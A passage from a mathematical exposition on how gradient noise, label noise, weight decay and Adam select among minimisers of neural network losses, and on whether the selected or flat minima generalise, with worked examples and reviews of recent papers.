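HV + VH = C_N.

The average drift per step is then −(η²/2)P∇³L[V], where P projects onto the tangent space. The fluctuations raise the loss by ½tr(HZ) on average, so the drift leads towards points where fluctuations of the same size would raise it less.

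### From Katzenberger's theorem to gradient descent

The argument above describes the motion near one point p, but over a long run the parameters move far from p. Katzenberger (1991), in *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential-Equation Forced onto a Manifold*, described the long-run motion for a general class of random processes in which a strong deterministic flow keeps forcing the state back onto a stable manifold of fixed points. Fatkullin, Kovačič and Vanden-Eijnden (2010), in *Reduced dynamics of stochastically perturbed gradient flows*, derived explicit equations for gradient flows. They also extended the method, less rigorously, to the random motion of kinks, which are sharp transitions between two states of a physical system.

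Li, Wang and Arora applied Katzenberger's theorem to stochastic gradient descent. They measure time in units of η⁻² steps, so that t = η²k after k steps. In these units, training approximately follows

dw = −(1/η)∇L(w) dt + C^(1/2) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The squared increments of Brownian motion are proportional to dt, so second-order terms survive in the chain rule. This stochastic chain rule, known as Itô's lemma, gives

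dΦ(w) = −(1/η)DΦ∇L dt + DΦ C^(1/2) dB + ½D²Φ[C] dt.

The first term would grow without limit as η → 0, but it is exactly zero, as in the proof for weak weight decay. Since the noise keeps w close to Γ, Φ(w) and w have the same limit, which solves

dw = P C^(1/2) dB + ½D²Φ[C] dt, starting from Φ(w₀).

The motion caused by noise therefore starts at the minimiser that gradient flow selects. As η → 0, the parameters after T/η² steps converge in distribution to the solution at time T. This theorem requires the Morse–Bott condition and a solution that stays in the basin of Γ. It applies directly to the discrete steps, so the differential equation for w is only motivation.

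### The second derivative of Φ

Katzenberger's theorem contains D²Φ but does not express it in terms of the loss. Li, Wang and Arora calculated it at the points of Γ by differentiating the identity DΦ∇L = 0. Let C_T = PCP be the tangent part of the noise covariance and C_M = (I − P)CP the part that links normal and tangent noise. With H⁺ for the pseudoinverse of H,

D²Φ[C] = −H⁺∇³L[C_T] − 2P∇³L[H⁺C_M] − P∇³L[V].

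The term with C_T keeps the parameters on Γ. A step along a tangent line leaves a curved manifold at second order, and this term moves the parameters back. This correction depends only on the shape of Γ, so it is the same for any two losses with the same minima.

The term with C_M matters when tangent and normal noise are correlated. Both terms appear in the earlier expansion of the endpoint from (1 + s, 1). Its quadratic part is the sum of (s²/8, s²/8), which comes from the tangent part of the displacement, and (s²/4, −s²/4), which comes from the combination of the tangent and normal parts.

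The last term contains the drift from purely normal noise. The Lyapunov operator of H turns a matrix V into HV + VH, and here we need its inverse, applied to C_N. In a basis of eigenvectors of H, the inverse divides the entry in row i and column j by λᵢ + λⱼ. We can also write

V = ∫ e^(−tH) C_N e^(−tH) dt, from t = 0 to ∞.

After a random step z, gradient flow returns to Γ approximately along e^(−tH)z, drifting slightly sideways. The integral adds up the squared displacement that causes this drift. The flow returns faster in steep directions, so noise of a given size contributes less to V there.

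### Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian

For label noise, let L be the average loss over the examples instead of the sum. At an exact fit, the gradient from example i is its label error times ∇fᵢ, up to sign. The noise covariance is therefore δ² times the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, or δ²H. The ∇fᵢ are all normal to Γ, so the tangent and mixed terms vanish, and so does the random motion along Γ.

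The equation HV + VH = δ²H has the solution V = (δ²/2)(I − P). Steeper directions receive more noise but also pull back harder, and the two effects cancel, so the fluctuations are equally large in every normal direction. Moreover, P∇³L[I − P] is the tangent part of ∇tr H, because the curvature in tangent directions stays zero to first order along Γ. The limiting equation is therefore

dw/dt = −(δ²/4) P∇tr H(w),

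the Riemannian gradient flow of the trace, at a speed proportional to δ². In the two-parameter example, tr H = a² + b², so the right-hand side is −(δ²/2)Pw. It makes a² − b² shrink as e^(−δ²t), which agrees with the factor 1 − η²δ² per step. This is the same path that weight decay follows, at the speed of λ = ηδ²/2.

Blanc and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that label noise lowers the trace, but only locally. Li, Wang and Arora explain that this analysis covers η^(−1.6) steps, in which the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. For η = 0.001, that is about 63,000 steps, compared with a million for η⁻². The decrease in the trace vanishes as η → 0, so the local analysis cannot describe a path of fixed length along Γ. In 2021, Damian and colleagues combined many local analyses to prove that training finds an approximately stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. Their result covers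 more losses, but it does not cover noise with a tangential component or show that the whole trajectory converges to a limit.

### Where label noise and weight decay part ways

The trace of H is the average squared length of the gradients ∇fᵢ, which usually differs from the squared length of w. In linear regression these gradients are the inputs, so the trace is the same everywhere and label noise causes no drift. In Musat's addition example, weight decay moves the weights from (0.5, 1.5) to the correct solution (1, 1). Label noise only moves them back and forth in the direction (1, 1), so their component in the kernel never changes.

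In a diagonal network with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the two methods can select opposite solutions. For the earlier constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, which comes from the input (2, 1), the trace is

16(u₁² + v₁²) + 4(u₂² + v₂²),

and its smallest value for given coefficients is 16|β₁| + 4|β₂|. Label noise therefore leads towards (0, 2), where the trace is 8, instead of (1, 0), where it is 16. Weight decay lowers the ℓ1 norm and leads towards (1, 0). A larger input makes the prediction more sensitive to its weights, so label noise penalises those weights more heavily.

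If every input is 1 or −1, the trace is four times the squared norm, and the two methods agree again. For this model, Li, Wang and Arora prove that the limiting flow reaches the minimiser of the trace, and they use this result to bound the number of examples needed to recover a sparse target. The proof is difficult because every stationary point has some weights equal to zero and lies on the boundary of the manifold, where the flow is undefined.

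### Isotropic noise

Noise is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction. With C = I, the Lyapunov equation gives V = ½H⁺, so the fluctuations are larger in flatter directions. Along Γ, ∇³L[H⁺] is the gradient of ln|H|₊, where |H|₊ is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The tangent noise survives too, so the limit combines Brownian motion on Γ with the drift

−¼P∇ln|H|₊.

Li, Wang and Arora write ½ instead of ¼, apparently by mistake, since their own formula for D²Φ gives ¼. The long-run distribution also supports ¼. When Γ has two normal directions, with curvatures λ₁ and λ₂, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) gives a density on Γ proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂). A drift with coefficient ½ would make the density proportional to 1/(λ₁λ₂).

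In the two-parameter example, the density per unit of length is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), which is highest at (1, 1). But this density is uniform in ln a, so in the long run the parameters spend as much time with a between 10 and 100 as with a between 1 and 10. They keep returning near (1, 1), but because the hyperbola is infinitely long, the fraction of time they spend there tends to zero. Label noise would instead bring them to (1, 1) and keep them close to it.

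### A drift that goes round in circles

In both special cases, the drift lowers a fixed function on Γ, but this isn't true for every kind of noise. The drift −½P∇³L[V] comes from differentiating only H in tr(HV), although V also changes along Γ. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) call such a drift a semi-gradient in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*.

Li, Wang and Arora construct a loss whose minima form a circle and which has at least three additional parameters, all zero on the circle. The curvature in each additional direction is high on one side of the circle and low on the other. Noise in that direction pushes the parameters towards lower curvature, which is clockwise on one half of the circle and anticlockwise on the other. The noise is stronger where it pushes anticlockwise, and because the additional directions are spaced evenly around the circle, the pushes add up to a constant anticlockwise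 speed. The parameters circle forever, so no function on Γ can decrease throughout the motion. Damian and colleagues had earlier observed this behaviour in experiments.

### Faster and slower kinds of noise

Shalova and colleagues study a wider class of methods, in which a random vector ξ with variance σ² in each entry enters the loss. For example, we can add ξ to the parameters before computing the gradient. Averaging over ξ then adds (σ²/2)tr ∇²L to the loss, up to smaller terms. In the two-parameter example near Γ, this changes the average gradient in the same way as weight decay with λ = σ².

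This drift takes about 1/(ησ²) steps. Label noise is in a class the paper calls degenerate, where averaging over ξ only adds a constant to the loss. Movement then depends on the random steps themselves and takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the values in one of the paper's simulations, these estimates are 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

| Noise | Steps needed for drift | What the drift lowers |
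|---|---|---|
| Added to the parameters | 1/(ησ²) | Trace of the Hessian |
| DropConnect | 1/(ησ²) | Total loss after removing each weight in turn |
| Label noise | 1/(η²σ²) | Trace of the Hessian |
| Random batches | No drift at either scale | – |

DropConnect sets each weight to zero with a small probability at every step and rescales the others. It discourages solutions that depend heavily on any single weight. In the two-parameter example, removing either weight makes the prediction 0 and the loss ½ everywhere on Γ. The function in the table is therefore constant, and DropConnect causes no drift at this rate. Dropout, the more common method, removes whole neurons instead of single weights and also acts on the faster scale.

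### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu extended the limiting equation to Adam and found that, under label noise, Adam lowers the sum of √Hᵢᵢ over the parameters instead of the trace, the sum of Hᵢᵢ.

Near Γ, the average squared gradient for parameter i is δ²Hᵢᵢ, so Adam's learning rate for that parameter settles at a multiple of 1/√Hᵢᵢ. If the learning rates were fixed numbers sᵢ, label noise would lower the sum of sᵢHᵢᵢ. With sᵢ = 1/√Hᵢᵢ, held constant while we differentiate, the gradient of this sum is

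Σᵢ ∇Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ = 2∇ Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ.

Adam can therefore settle only where the sum of √Hᵢᵢ is stationary along Γ. Momentum doesn't affect this result. Unlike the trace, the sum of square roots depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the parameters can change which minimiser Adam selects.

In the two-parameter example, the new function is |a| + |b|, which is again smallest at (1, 1) on the positive branch. In diagonal networks with inputs of 1 and −1, it favours a small sum of √|βᵢ|, and so favours zero coefficients more strongly than the ℓ1 norm does. But this function isn't convex, so Adam may stop at a local minimum that isn't the smallest. For the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, the corresponding function is 2√|β₁| + √|β₂| up to a constant. It is smallest at (0, 2) but has another local minimum at (1, 0), and Adam may stop at either. Under plain gradient descent with label noise, the only local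 minimum is (0, 2).

In experiments with 10,000 inputs, of which 50 mattered, Adam's test loss fell sharply at about 420 training examples, while stochastic gradient descent's fell more gradually. In matrix factorisation with two and five layers, Adam reached a lower sum of √Hᵢᵢ than stochastic gradient descent but a higher trace of H, and it recovered the low-rank matrix less well.

The theorem assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η², where β₂ is the fraction of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. The average then changes as slowly as the parameters drift. With the common settings β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the average covers about the last 1,000 steps, while the drift takes about a million. The matrix experiments used these settings and still matched the prediction. A more serious gap is that the theorem leaves out weight decay, which practitioners often combine with Adam.

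### How realistic is the limit?

Small steps make the analysis possible partly because they keep training in one basin. According to Li, Wang and Arora, jumping to another basin generally takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η, far more than η⁻². But if η tends to zero while the training time ηk stays fixed, the effect of the noise disappears and the endpoint is Φ(w₀). As with weight decay, a real run lies between the two limits.

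For label noise in the two-parameter example, the drift depends on δ² times the sum of the squared step sizes. With δ = 0.5, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 reduce a² − b² by about 22%, while the same number of steps of size 0.1 remove nearly all of it. Under a schedule that lowers the step size, most of the movement along Γ therefore happens while the steps are still large.

The noise also has to persist on Γ. The most common kind, which comes from choosing random batches, vanishes there when the model fits every example exactly, because every example then has zero gradient. Label errors that stay fixed throughout training don't change this, since the model can fit them like any other targets. Label noise causes drift only if it is redrawn at every step. Wojtowytsch argues that modelling the noise as constant therefore misrepresents the training of overparametrised networks, and that with small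 steps the parameters should converge to a nearby minimiser.

The measure of flatness also depends on how the noise fades near Γ. Wojtowytsch studies isotropic noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, at the critical strength where the long-run distribution collapses onto Γ. With two normal directions, the limiting density on Γ is inversely proportional to the arithmetic–geometric mean of λ₁ and λ₂, which lies between their arithmetic and geometric means. The density at a point with curvatures 1 and 0.01 is then about 3.8 times as high as at a point where both are 1, whereas constant noise would make it 10 times as high. The model is still simplified, because real batch noise acts only in certain directions.

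Batch noise can nevertheless change the endpoint before it fades. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, model it as a random term that shrinks with the loss. They prove that, for small enough steps, the network converges with high probability to the exact fit that gradient flow would select from smaller starting weights. The starting weight αᵢ becomes

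αᵢ exp(−2ηmᵢ ∫ L dt),

where mᵢ is the average squared value of input i and L is a quarter of the mean squared error. Slower training gives a larger integral and a solution closer to the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit. The correction resembles the one from finite steps and vanishes as η → 0, because the integral stays finite.

If a model cannot fit its data, batch noise persists even at a minimum. The limiting equation still applies when the local minima form a manifold, but the noise covariance weights each ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ by the squared error on example i. This covariance may not be proportional to the Hessian, so the drift may not lower the Hessian's trace.

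## Does the selected minimiser predict better on new data?

All points of Γ fit the training data equally well, so they can differ only in their predictions for new inputs. In the two-parameter example these predictions also agree, but in most other models, how well the selected minimiser predicts depends on how the selection relates to the function that generated the data. We can calculate this exactly only for linear regression.

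### Linear regression without noise

Suppose that a true parameter vector w* generated the targets, so y = Xw*. Let d be the number of input features, which here equals D, and suppose that new inputs are isotropic, meaning that E[xxᵀ] = I. The test error of w is then

E[(w · x − w* · x)²] = ‖w − w*‖².

Gradient flow ends at Φ(w₀) = X⁺y + Pw₀, where P = I − X⁺X is the projection onto ker X, the Hessian kernel. Since X⁺y = X⁺Xw* = w* − Pw*, we get

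Φ(w₀) − w* = P(w₀ − w*), so the test error is ‖P(w₀ − w*)‖².

Gradient flow leaves only the kernel part of the starting error. In Musat's addition example, the starting error is w₀ − w* = (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, 0). Its projection onto the kernel direction (1, −1) has squared length ½, which equals the squared distance from the endpoint (0.5, 1.5) to w*.

If the training inputs are isotropic and normally distributed, ker X is a random subspace with no preferred direction. The average of P must then be a multiple of the identity, and since P has trace d − n, that average is (1 − n/d)I. The test error therefore averages (1 − n/d)‖w₀ − w*‖². From a zero start, this is

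(1 − n/d)‖w*‖².

With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the least-norm fit is only 10% better than always predicting zero. If w* is equally likely to point in any direction, no other method does better on average. The data contain no information about Pw*, and each possible value is as likely as its negative, so zero is the best guess. A method can do better only by using other knowledge about w*.

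The starting point can contain such knowledge. The table gives the average test error for n = 100, d = 1,000 and ‖w*‖ = 1. The last column gives the error after very weak weight decay has acted for a very long time, which removes the kernel component of w₀.

| Start | Error after gradient flow | Error after long weak decay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random, standard deviation 0.1 per weight | 9.9 | 0.9 |
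| Pretrained, at distance 0.2 from w* | 0.036 | 0.9 |

Weight decay removes the kernel component of the starting weights, which improves predictions on new data if that component is random noise but makes them much worse if it holds useful information from pretraining.

Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that the flow's preference for small ‖w − w₀‖ explains generalisation in linear regression through standard norm-based bounds. When the flow starts at zero, these bounds are roughly of order ‖w‖R/√n, where R is the typical length of an input. Isotropic inputs have length of about √d, so the bound is informative only when n exceeds d. Generalising from fewer examples requires inputs far from isotropic, or a better match between the selection and w*.

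### When fitting noise does no harm

Adding independent errors ε with variance σ² to the training targets changes the endpoint by X⁺ε, whose squared length is εᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. For isotropic normal inputs, the average of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is I/(d − n − 1), so the noise adds σ²n/(d − n − 1) to the average test error. The table gives both parts of the error for n = 100 and a zero start.

| d | Error from the missed signal | Error from noise |
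|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.02‖w*‖² | 100σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.90‖w*‖² | 0.11σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.99‖w*‖² | 0.01σ² |

When d is barely larger than n, X has some very small singular values, and fitting the noise requires very large weights. These large weights produce the peak in the "double descent" curve that Vardi describes. Test error rises until the model is just large enough to fit the data, then falls as the model grows further.

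With isotropic inputs, making d large enough for the noise to be harmless leaves most of the signal unlearned. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler showed in 2020, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, when both errors can be small. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Let k be the smallest number for which the eigenvalues after the k-th add up to at least a constant times nλₖ₊₁. Up to constants, the noise then adds

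σ²(k/n + n/R_k), where R_k = (Σᵢ λᵢ)²/Σᵢ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

R_k is the effective number of low-variance directions. The noise is harmless if k is much smaller than n and R_k is much larger than n. For the fit to recover the signal too, the sum of all the eigenvalues should be small compared with nλ₁.

For example, take 1,000 training examples with ten strong features of variance 1 and a million weak features of variance 0.00001. Let r be the part of the targets that the strong features leave unexplained. The weak features can fit any r, and the matrix of inner products between their values on different examples is close to 10I. The smallest squared norm of their weights is therefore about ‖r‖²/10. The least-norm fit minimises

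‖w_strong‖² + ‖r‖²/10,

which is ridge regression on the ten strong features with a penalty of 10. With 1,000 examples, this penalty shrinks their weights by only 1%. The weak features fit the noise with weights of squared norm of about 100σ², but because the features themselves vary so little, they add only 0.001σ² to the test error. The strong features add about 0.01σ².

However, *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that ReLU networks overfit when they fit noisy regression data exactly.

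### Sparse targets

Knowing that w* has few nonzero coefficients can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In their work on label noise, Li and colleagues compare two ways of training the diagonal network βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² when only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero. The only noise in the targets is the label noise added during training, and the inputs are either normally distributed or have random entries of 1 and −1.

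In the lazy regime, gradient descent has an expected test error of at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖², for any step sizes and number of steps. As in linear regression, the linearised model never learns the part of w* in ker X. Reducing the error to 10% of ‖w*‖² therefore takes at least 0.9d examples.

With label noise, on the order of κ ln d examples are enough to get arbitrarily close to the true coefficients, with high probability and from almost any start, including one in the lazy regime. An earlier bound was of order κ², and no method can improve on κ ln d by more than a constant factor. For d = 10,000 and κ = 50, κ ln d is about 460, while the lazy regime needs 9,000 examples for an error of 10%. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but Adam needed close to κ ln d examples in the earlier experiments at this size. The theorem also requires small enough steps and long enough training, but gives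 no practical bound on either.

The gain comes from the ℓ1 norm, which label noise minimises in this model when all inputs have the same scale. (For normal inputs the norm is slightly weighted, which complicates the proof.) Let S be the set of nonzero true coefficients. Every other exact fit is w* + v with v in ker X, and

‖w* + v‖₁ ≥ ‖w*‖₁ − Σ |vᵢ| over S + Σ |vᵢ| outside S.

The true coefficients therefore have the smallest ℓ1 norm if every nonzero kernel vector has more than half of its ℓ1 norm outside S. A typical kernel vector spreads over all d coordinates and easily meets this condition, but every kernel vector has to meet it, and for random inputs this takes on the order of κ ln d examples.

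The ℓ1 norm helps only because the truth is sparse. In the earlier example with the single constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, a large start, a vanishing start and label noise select three different exact fits. Assuming new inputs are isotropic, the table shows the test error of each fit for three possible truths, all consistent with the training example.

| Selected fit | Truth (0.8, 0.4) | Truth (1, 0) | Truth (0, 2) |
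|---|---|---|---|
| Large start: (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Vanishing start: (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Label noise: (0, 2) | 3.2 | 5 | 0 |

Two of the truths are equally sparse, but minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers only (1, 0), because a coefficient on a larger input can be smaller and still fit the same target. One example isn't enough data for the kernel condition to hold for both truths.

### Wide quadratic networks

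Low rank can play the same role as sparsity. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies networks whose neurons square their inputs. The predictions depend on the weight matrix W only through Z = WWᵀ, a d × d matrix whose rank is at most the number of neurons. A "teacher" network of the same kind generates the data, and a "student" network has to recover the teacher's matrix. The analysis covers the limit of large d, with both widths growing in proportion to d and the number of examples in proportion to d².

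If gradient flow with weight decay first converges and the decay then tends to zero, the selected exact fit is the one with the smallest ‖W‖². Since ‖W‖² equals the trace of Z, this is also the fit whose Z has the smallest nuclear norm.

How firmly this is established depends on the student's width:

- If the student has at least d neurons, the problem is convex in Z, and earlier work had already shown that the flow with decay reaches the global minimum.
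- For fewer neurons, down to the rank of that minimum, Martin and colleagues derive the same conclusion from simplified equations. They leave the simplifications unproved, but the predictions agree closely with simulations.
- For still narrower students, they have only indirect evidence, from a version of the dynamics with added noise.

Their formulas give the following numbers of examples needed to recover a teacher with 0.3d neurons exactly when there is no noise. The last column is a conjecture based on simulations.

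| Student's neurons | Exact fit becomes unique | Vanishing decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35d | 0.306d² | 0.299d² | 0.289d² |
| 0.7d | 0.378d² | 0.327d² | 0.378d² |

With 0.7d neurons, gradient flow with vanishing weight decay recovers the teacher while infinitely many exact fits remain, but without decay it does so only once the teacher is the only exact fit. With 0.35d neurons, the student's limited rank excludes most wrong solutions, and the flow without decay needs slightly fewer examples than with vanishing decay. Below the recovery threshold, the test error without decay depends strongly on the variance of the initial weights, as in linear regression.

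The least-norm fit has a much larger advantage when the teacher's rank is negligible compared with d. Training with vanishing weight decay then recovers the teacher from far fewer than d² examples, even though a student with at least d/2 neurons has many exact fits until the number of examples n reaches d²/4.

The derivation uses normally distributed matrices with the same covariance in place of the products of inputs that a real quadratic network would use. Martin and colleagues conjecture that this substitution makes no difference in the limit, and simulations of the two versions at d = 150 looked very similar.

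### Do flat minima generalise?

Large steps and gradient noise often lead to flatter minima, so it matters whether flatness improves predictions. The standard objection, raised by Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and another down by the same factor can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. The same is true of deep linear networks. In the two-parameter example, the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), but the predictions are identical.

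Sharp minima can generalise well. Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that this doesn't mean flat minima can generalise badly. Rescaling can make any minimum sharper, but there is a limit to how flat it can make a given function.

One reply to the objection is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't affect. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites several such measures, including relative flatness and normalised flat minima. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes another, based on information geometry, with a bound on the gap between training and test error. However, it says the bound decreases as this sharpness increases, which contradicts its conclusion that flatter minima generalise better.

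A measure of flatness can be lowest at the wrong function even if rescaling doesn't affect it. For the diagonal network with one training example, the smallest Hessian trace among all parameters that give the same coefficients depends only on the function, so rescaling can't change it. Among the coefficients that fit the example, this trace is lowest at (0, 2), which has the largest test error in the table above if the true coefficients are (1, 0).

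The threshold for calling a minimum flat also matters. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) considers bounds that apply to every minimum whose Hessian trace is below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the bounds are useless, because networks that fit the training data but predict badly can be rescaled to fall below it.

Measurements on practical networks give little support to flatness as a general explanation for better prediction on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested several rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness on image and language models, both trained from scratch and fine-tuned. Sharpness correlated poorly with test performance and better with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different distribution.

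Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the answer changes even between small variants of a two-layer ReLU network. Without biases, all the flattest networks generalised on their task. With biases, some of the flattest networks did not, and neither did the networks found by an algorithm that seeks flat minima. With a simple form of layer normalisation, some of the flattest networks still generalised badly, but the algorithm found ones that generalised well, so flatness can't be the whole reason for its success in that case.

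### Stable minima of ReLU networks

Several recent theorems ask how well a two-layer ReLU network predicts if its sharpness S is within the stability limit of 2/η, regardless of how training reached it. Let neuron k have incoming weights wₖ and outgoing weight vₖ. For a network whose neurons all have different activation boundaries, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that

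Σₖ gₖ|vₖ|‖wₖ‖ ≤ S/2 − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L).

Here R bounds the length of the inputs, L is half the mean squared error on the training data, and gₖ measures how much of the data lies on each side of neuron k's boundary. Rescaling a neuron does not change |vₖ|‖wₖ‖, so the left side depends only on the function, which avoids the objection of Dinh and colleagues. A flat network can't compute a very irregular function where there is plenty of data, though a sharp network can still compute a smooth one.

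With a single input, the network is a piecewise linear function. Each neuron adds a kink, and |vₖwₖ| is the size of the change in slope there, so flatness limits the total bending. Qiao and colleagues had already used this in 2024 to prove that stable minima cannot overfit inside the range of the data. If the training error is below the noise level, the error against the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate.

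Qiao and colleagues show that when the targets are noisy, every exact fit is sharp, and gradient descent can't settle at one unless its step size is of order 1/n² or smaller. Large steps help here by keeping the parameters away from Γ rather than by choosing among exact fits.

The guarantee becomes much weaker as the input dimension d grows. For inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1, a neuron whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre has a weight gₖ of about (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = ½, this is 1/8 for d = 1 and 1/4,096 for d = 10. A neuron near the edge of the ball can therefore have very large weights without making the minimum sharp, because it responds to so few examples. A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many such neurons, each fitting its own small part of the data.

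Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error for stable minima still tends to zero as n grows. With d inputs, though, the gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) in the worst case. For networks with small weights, it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. By these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data for small-weight networks, but for stable minima it can take 45 times as much with ten inputs and 47 million times as much with 50. Even with one input, the guarantee is weaker if it covers the ends of the input range, where the worst-case squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2).

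In one of the paper's experiments, a network with 2,048 neurons learned a linear function of ten inputs from 512 examples with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all the neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.055. The paper calls these training errors at one point, but they only make sense as errors against the noiseless function, since a training error of 0.055 would itself indicate overfitting. The runs show that a flat solution can overfit badly, but they don't isolate the effect of step size or weight decay because both settings changed.

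The loss function matters as well. Under the logistic loss, Qiao and Wang construct networks with one input that fit any set of labels, including random ones, and are still arbitrarily flat. If the network predicts every label with confidence γ, the sharpness is at most of order

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ),

which tends to zero as γ grows. The logistic loss has almost no curvature where the model is very confident, even if it is confidently wrong about new data. Qiao and Wang recover good guarantees only in the region between inputs where the predictions remain uncertain, and only under the further assumption that training has already found a solution that generalises to some extent.

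### Strong penalties on pretrained networks

In the linear example, long training with weak decay raised the error of a pretrained start from 0.036 to 0.9. Whittle and colleagues tested whether error rises similarly in two pretrained networks. They fine-tuned ResNet18, an image network, to predict people's ages from the UTKFace photographs, and DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. For both tasks they used a squared loss and added a little noise to the training targets. They compared ordinary ridge, anchored ridge and arc ridge, which stops training early along its original path, over a range of strengths. All three also used early stopping based on validation data.

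With strong penalties, the test error rose sharply under ordinary and anchored ridge, but only mildly under arc ridge. With weak penalties, the three methods performed about equally well. The theory predicts this similarity because early stopping ends training before a weak penalty can move the parameters far along Γ.

The evidence is limited to three runs per setting for the photographs and two for the reviews. At the strongest penalty, Whittle and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 for the photographs and 30 for the reviews.

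They attribute the damage to drift along Γ, which destroys useful pretrained features. This is plausible for ordinary ridge, which pulls all the pretrained weights towards zero. But strong anchored ridge holds the weights close to their pretrained values, so it should largely preserve the features. Both networks also had a new output layer with random starting weights, and anchored ridge holds those weights near their starting values too. The high test error under anchored ridge could therefore mean that the new layer had barely learned the task. Freezing or anchoring only the pretrained layers would help to distinguish the two explanations.
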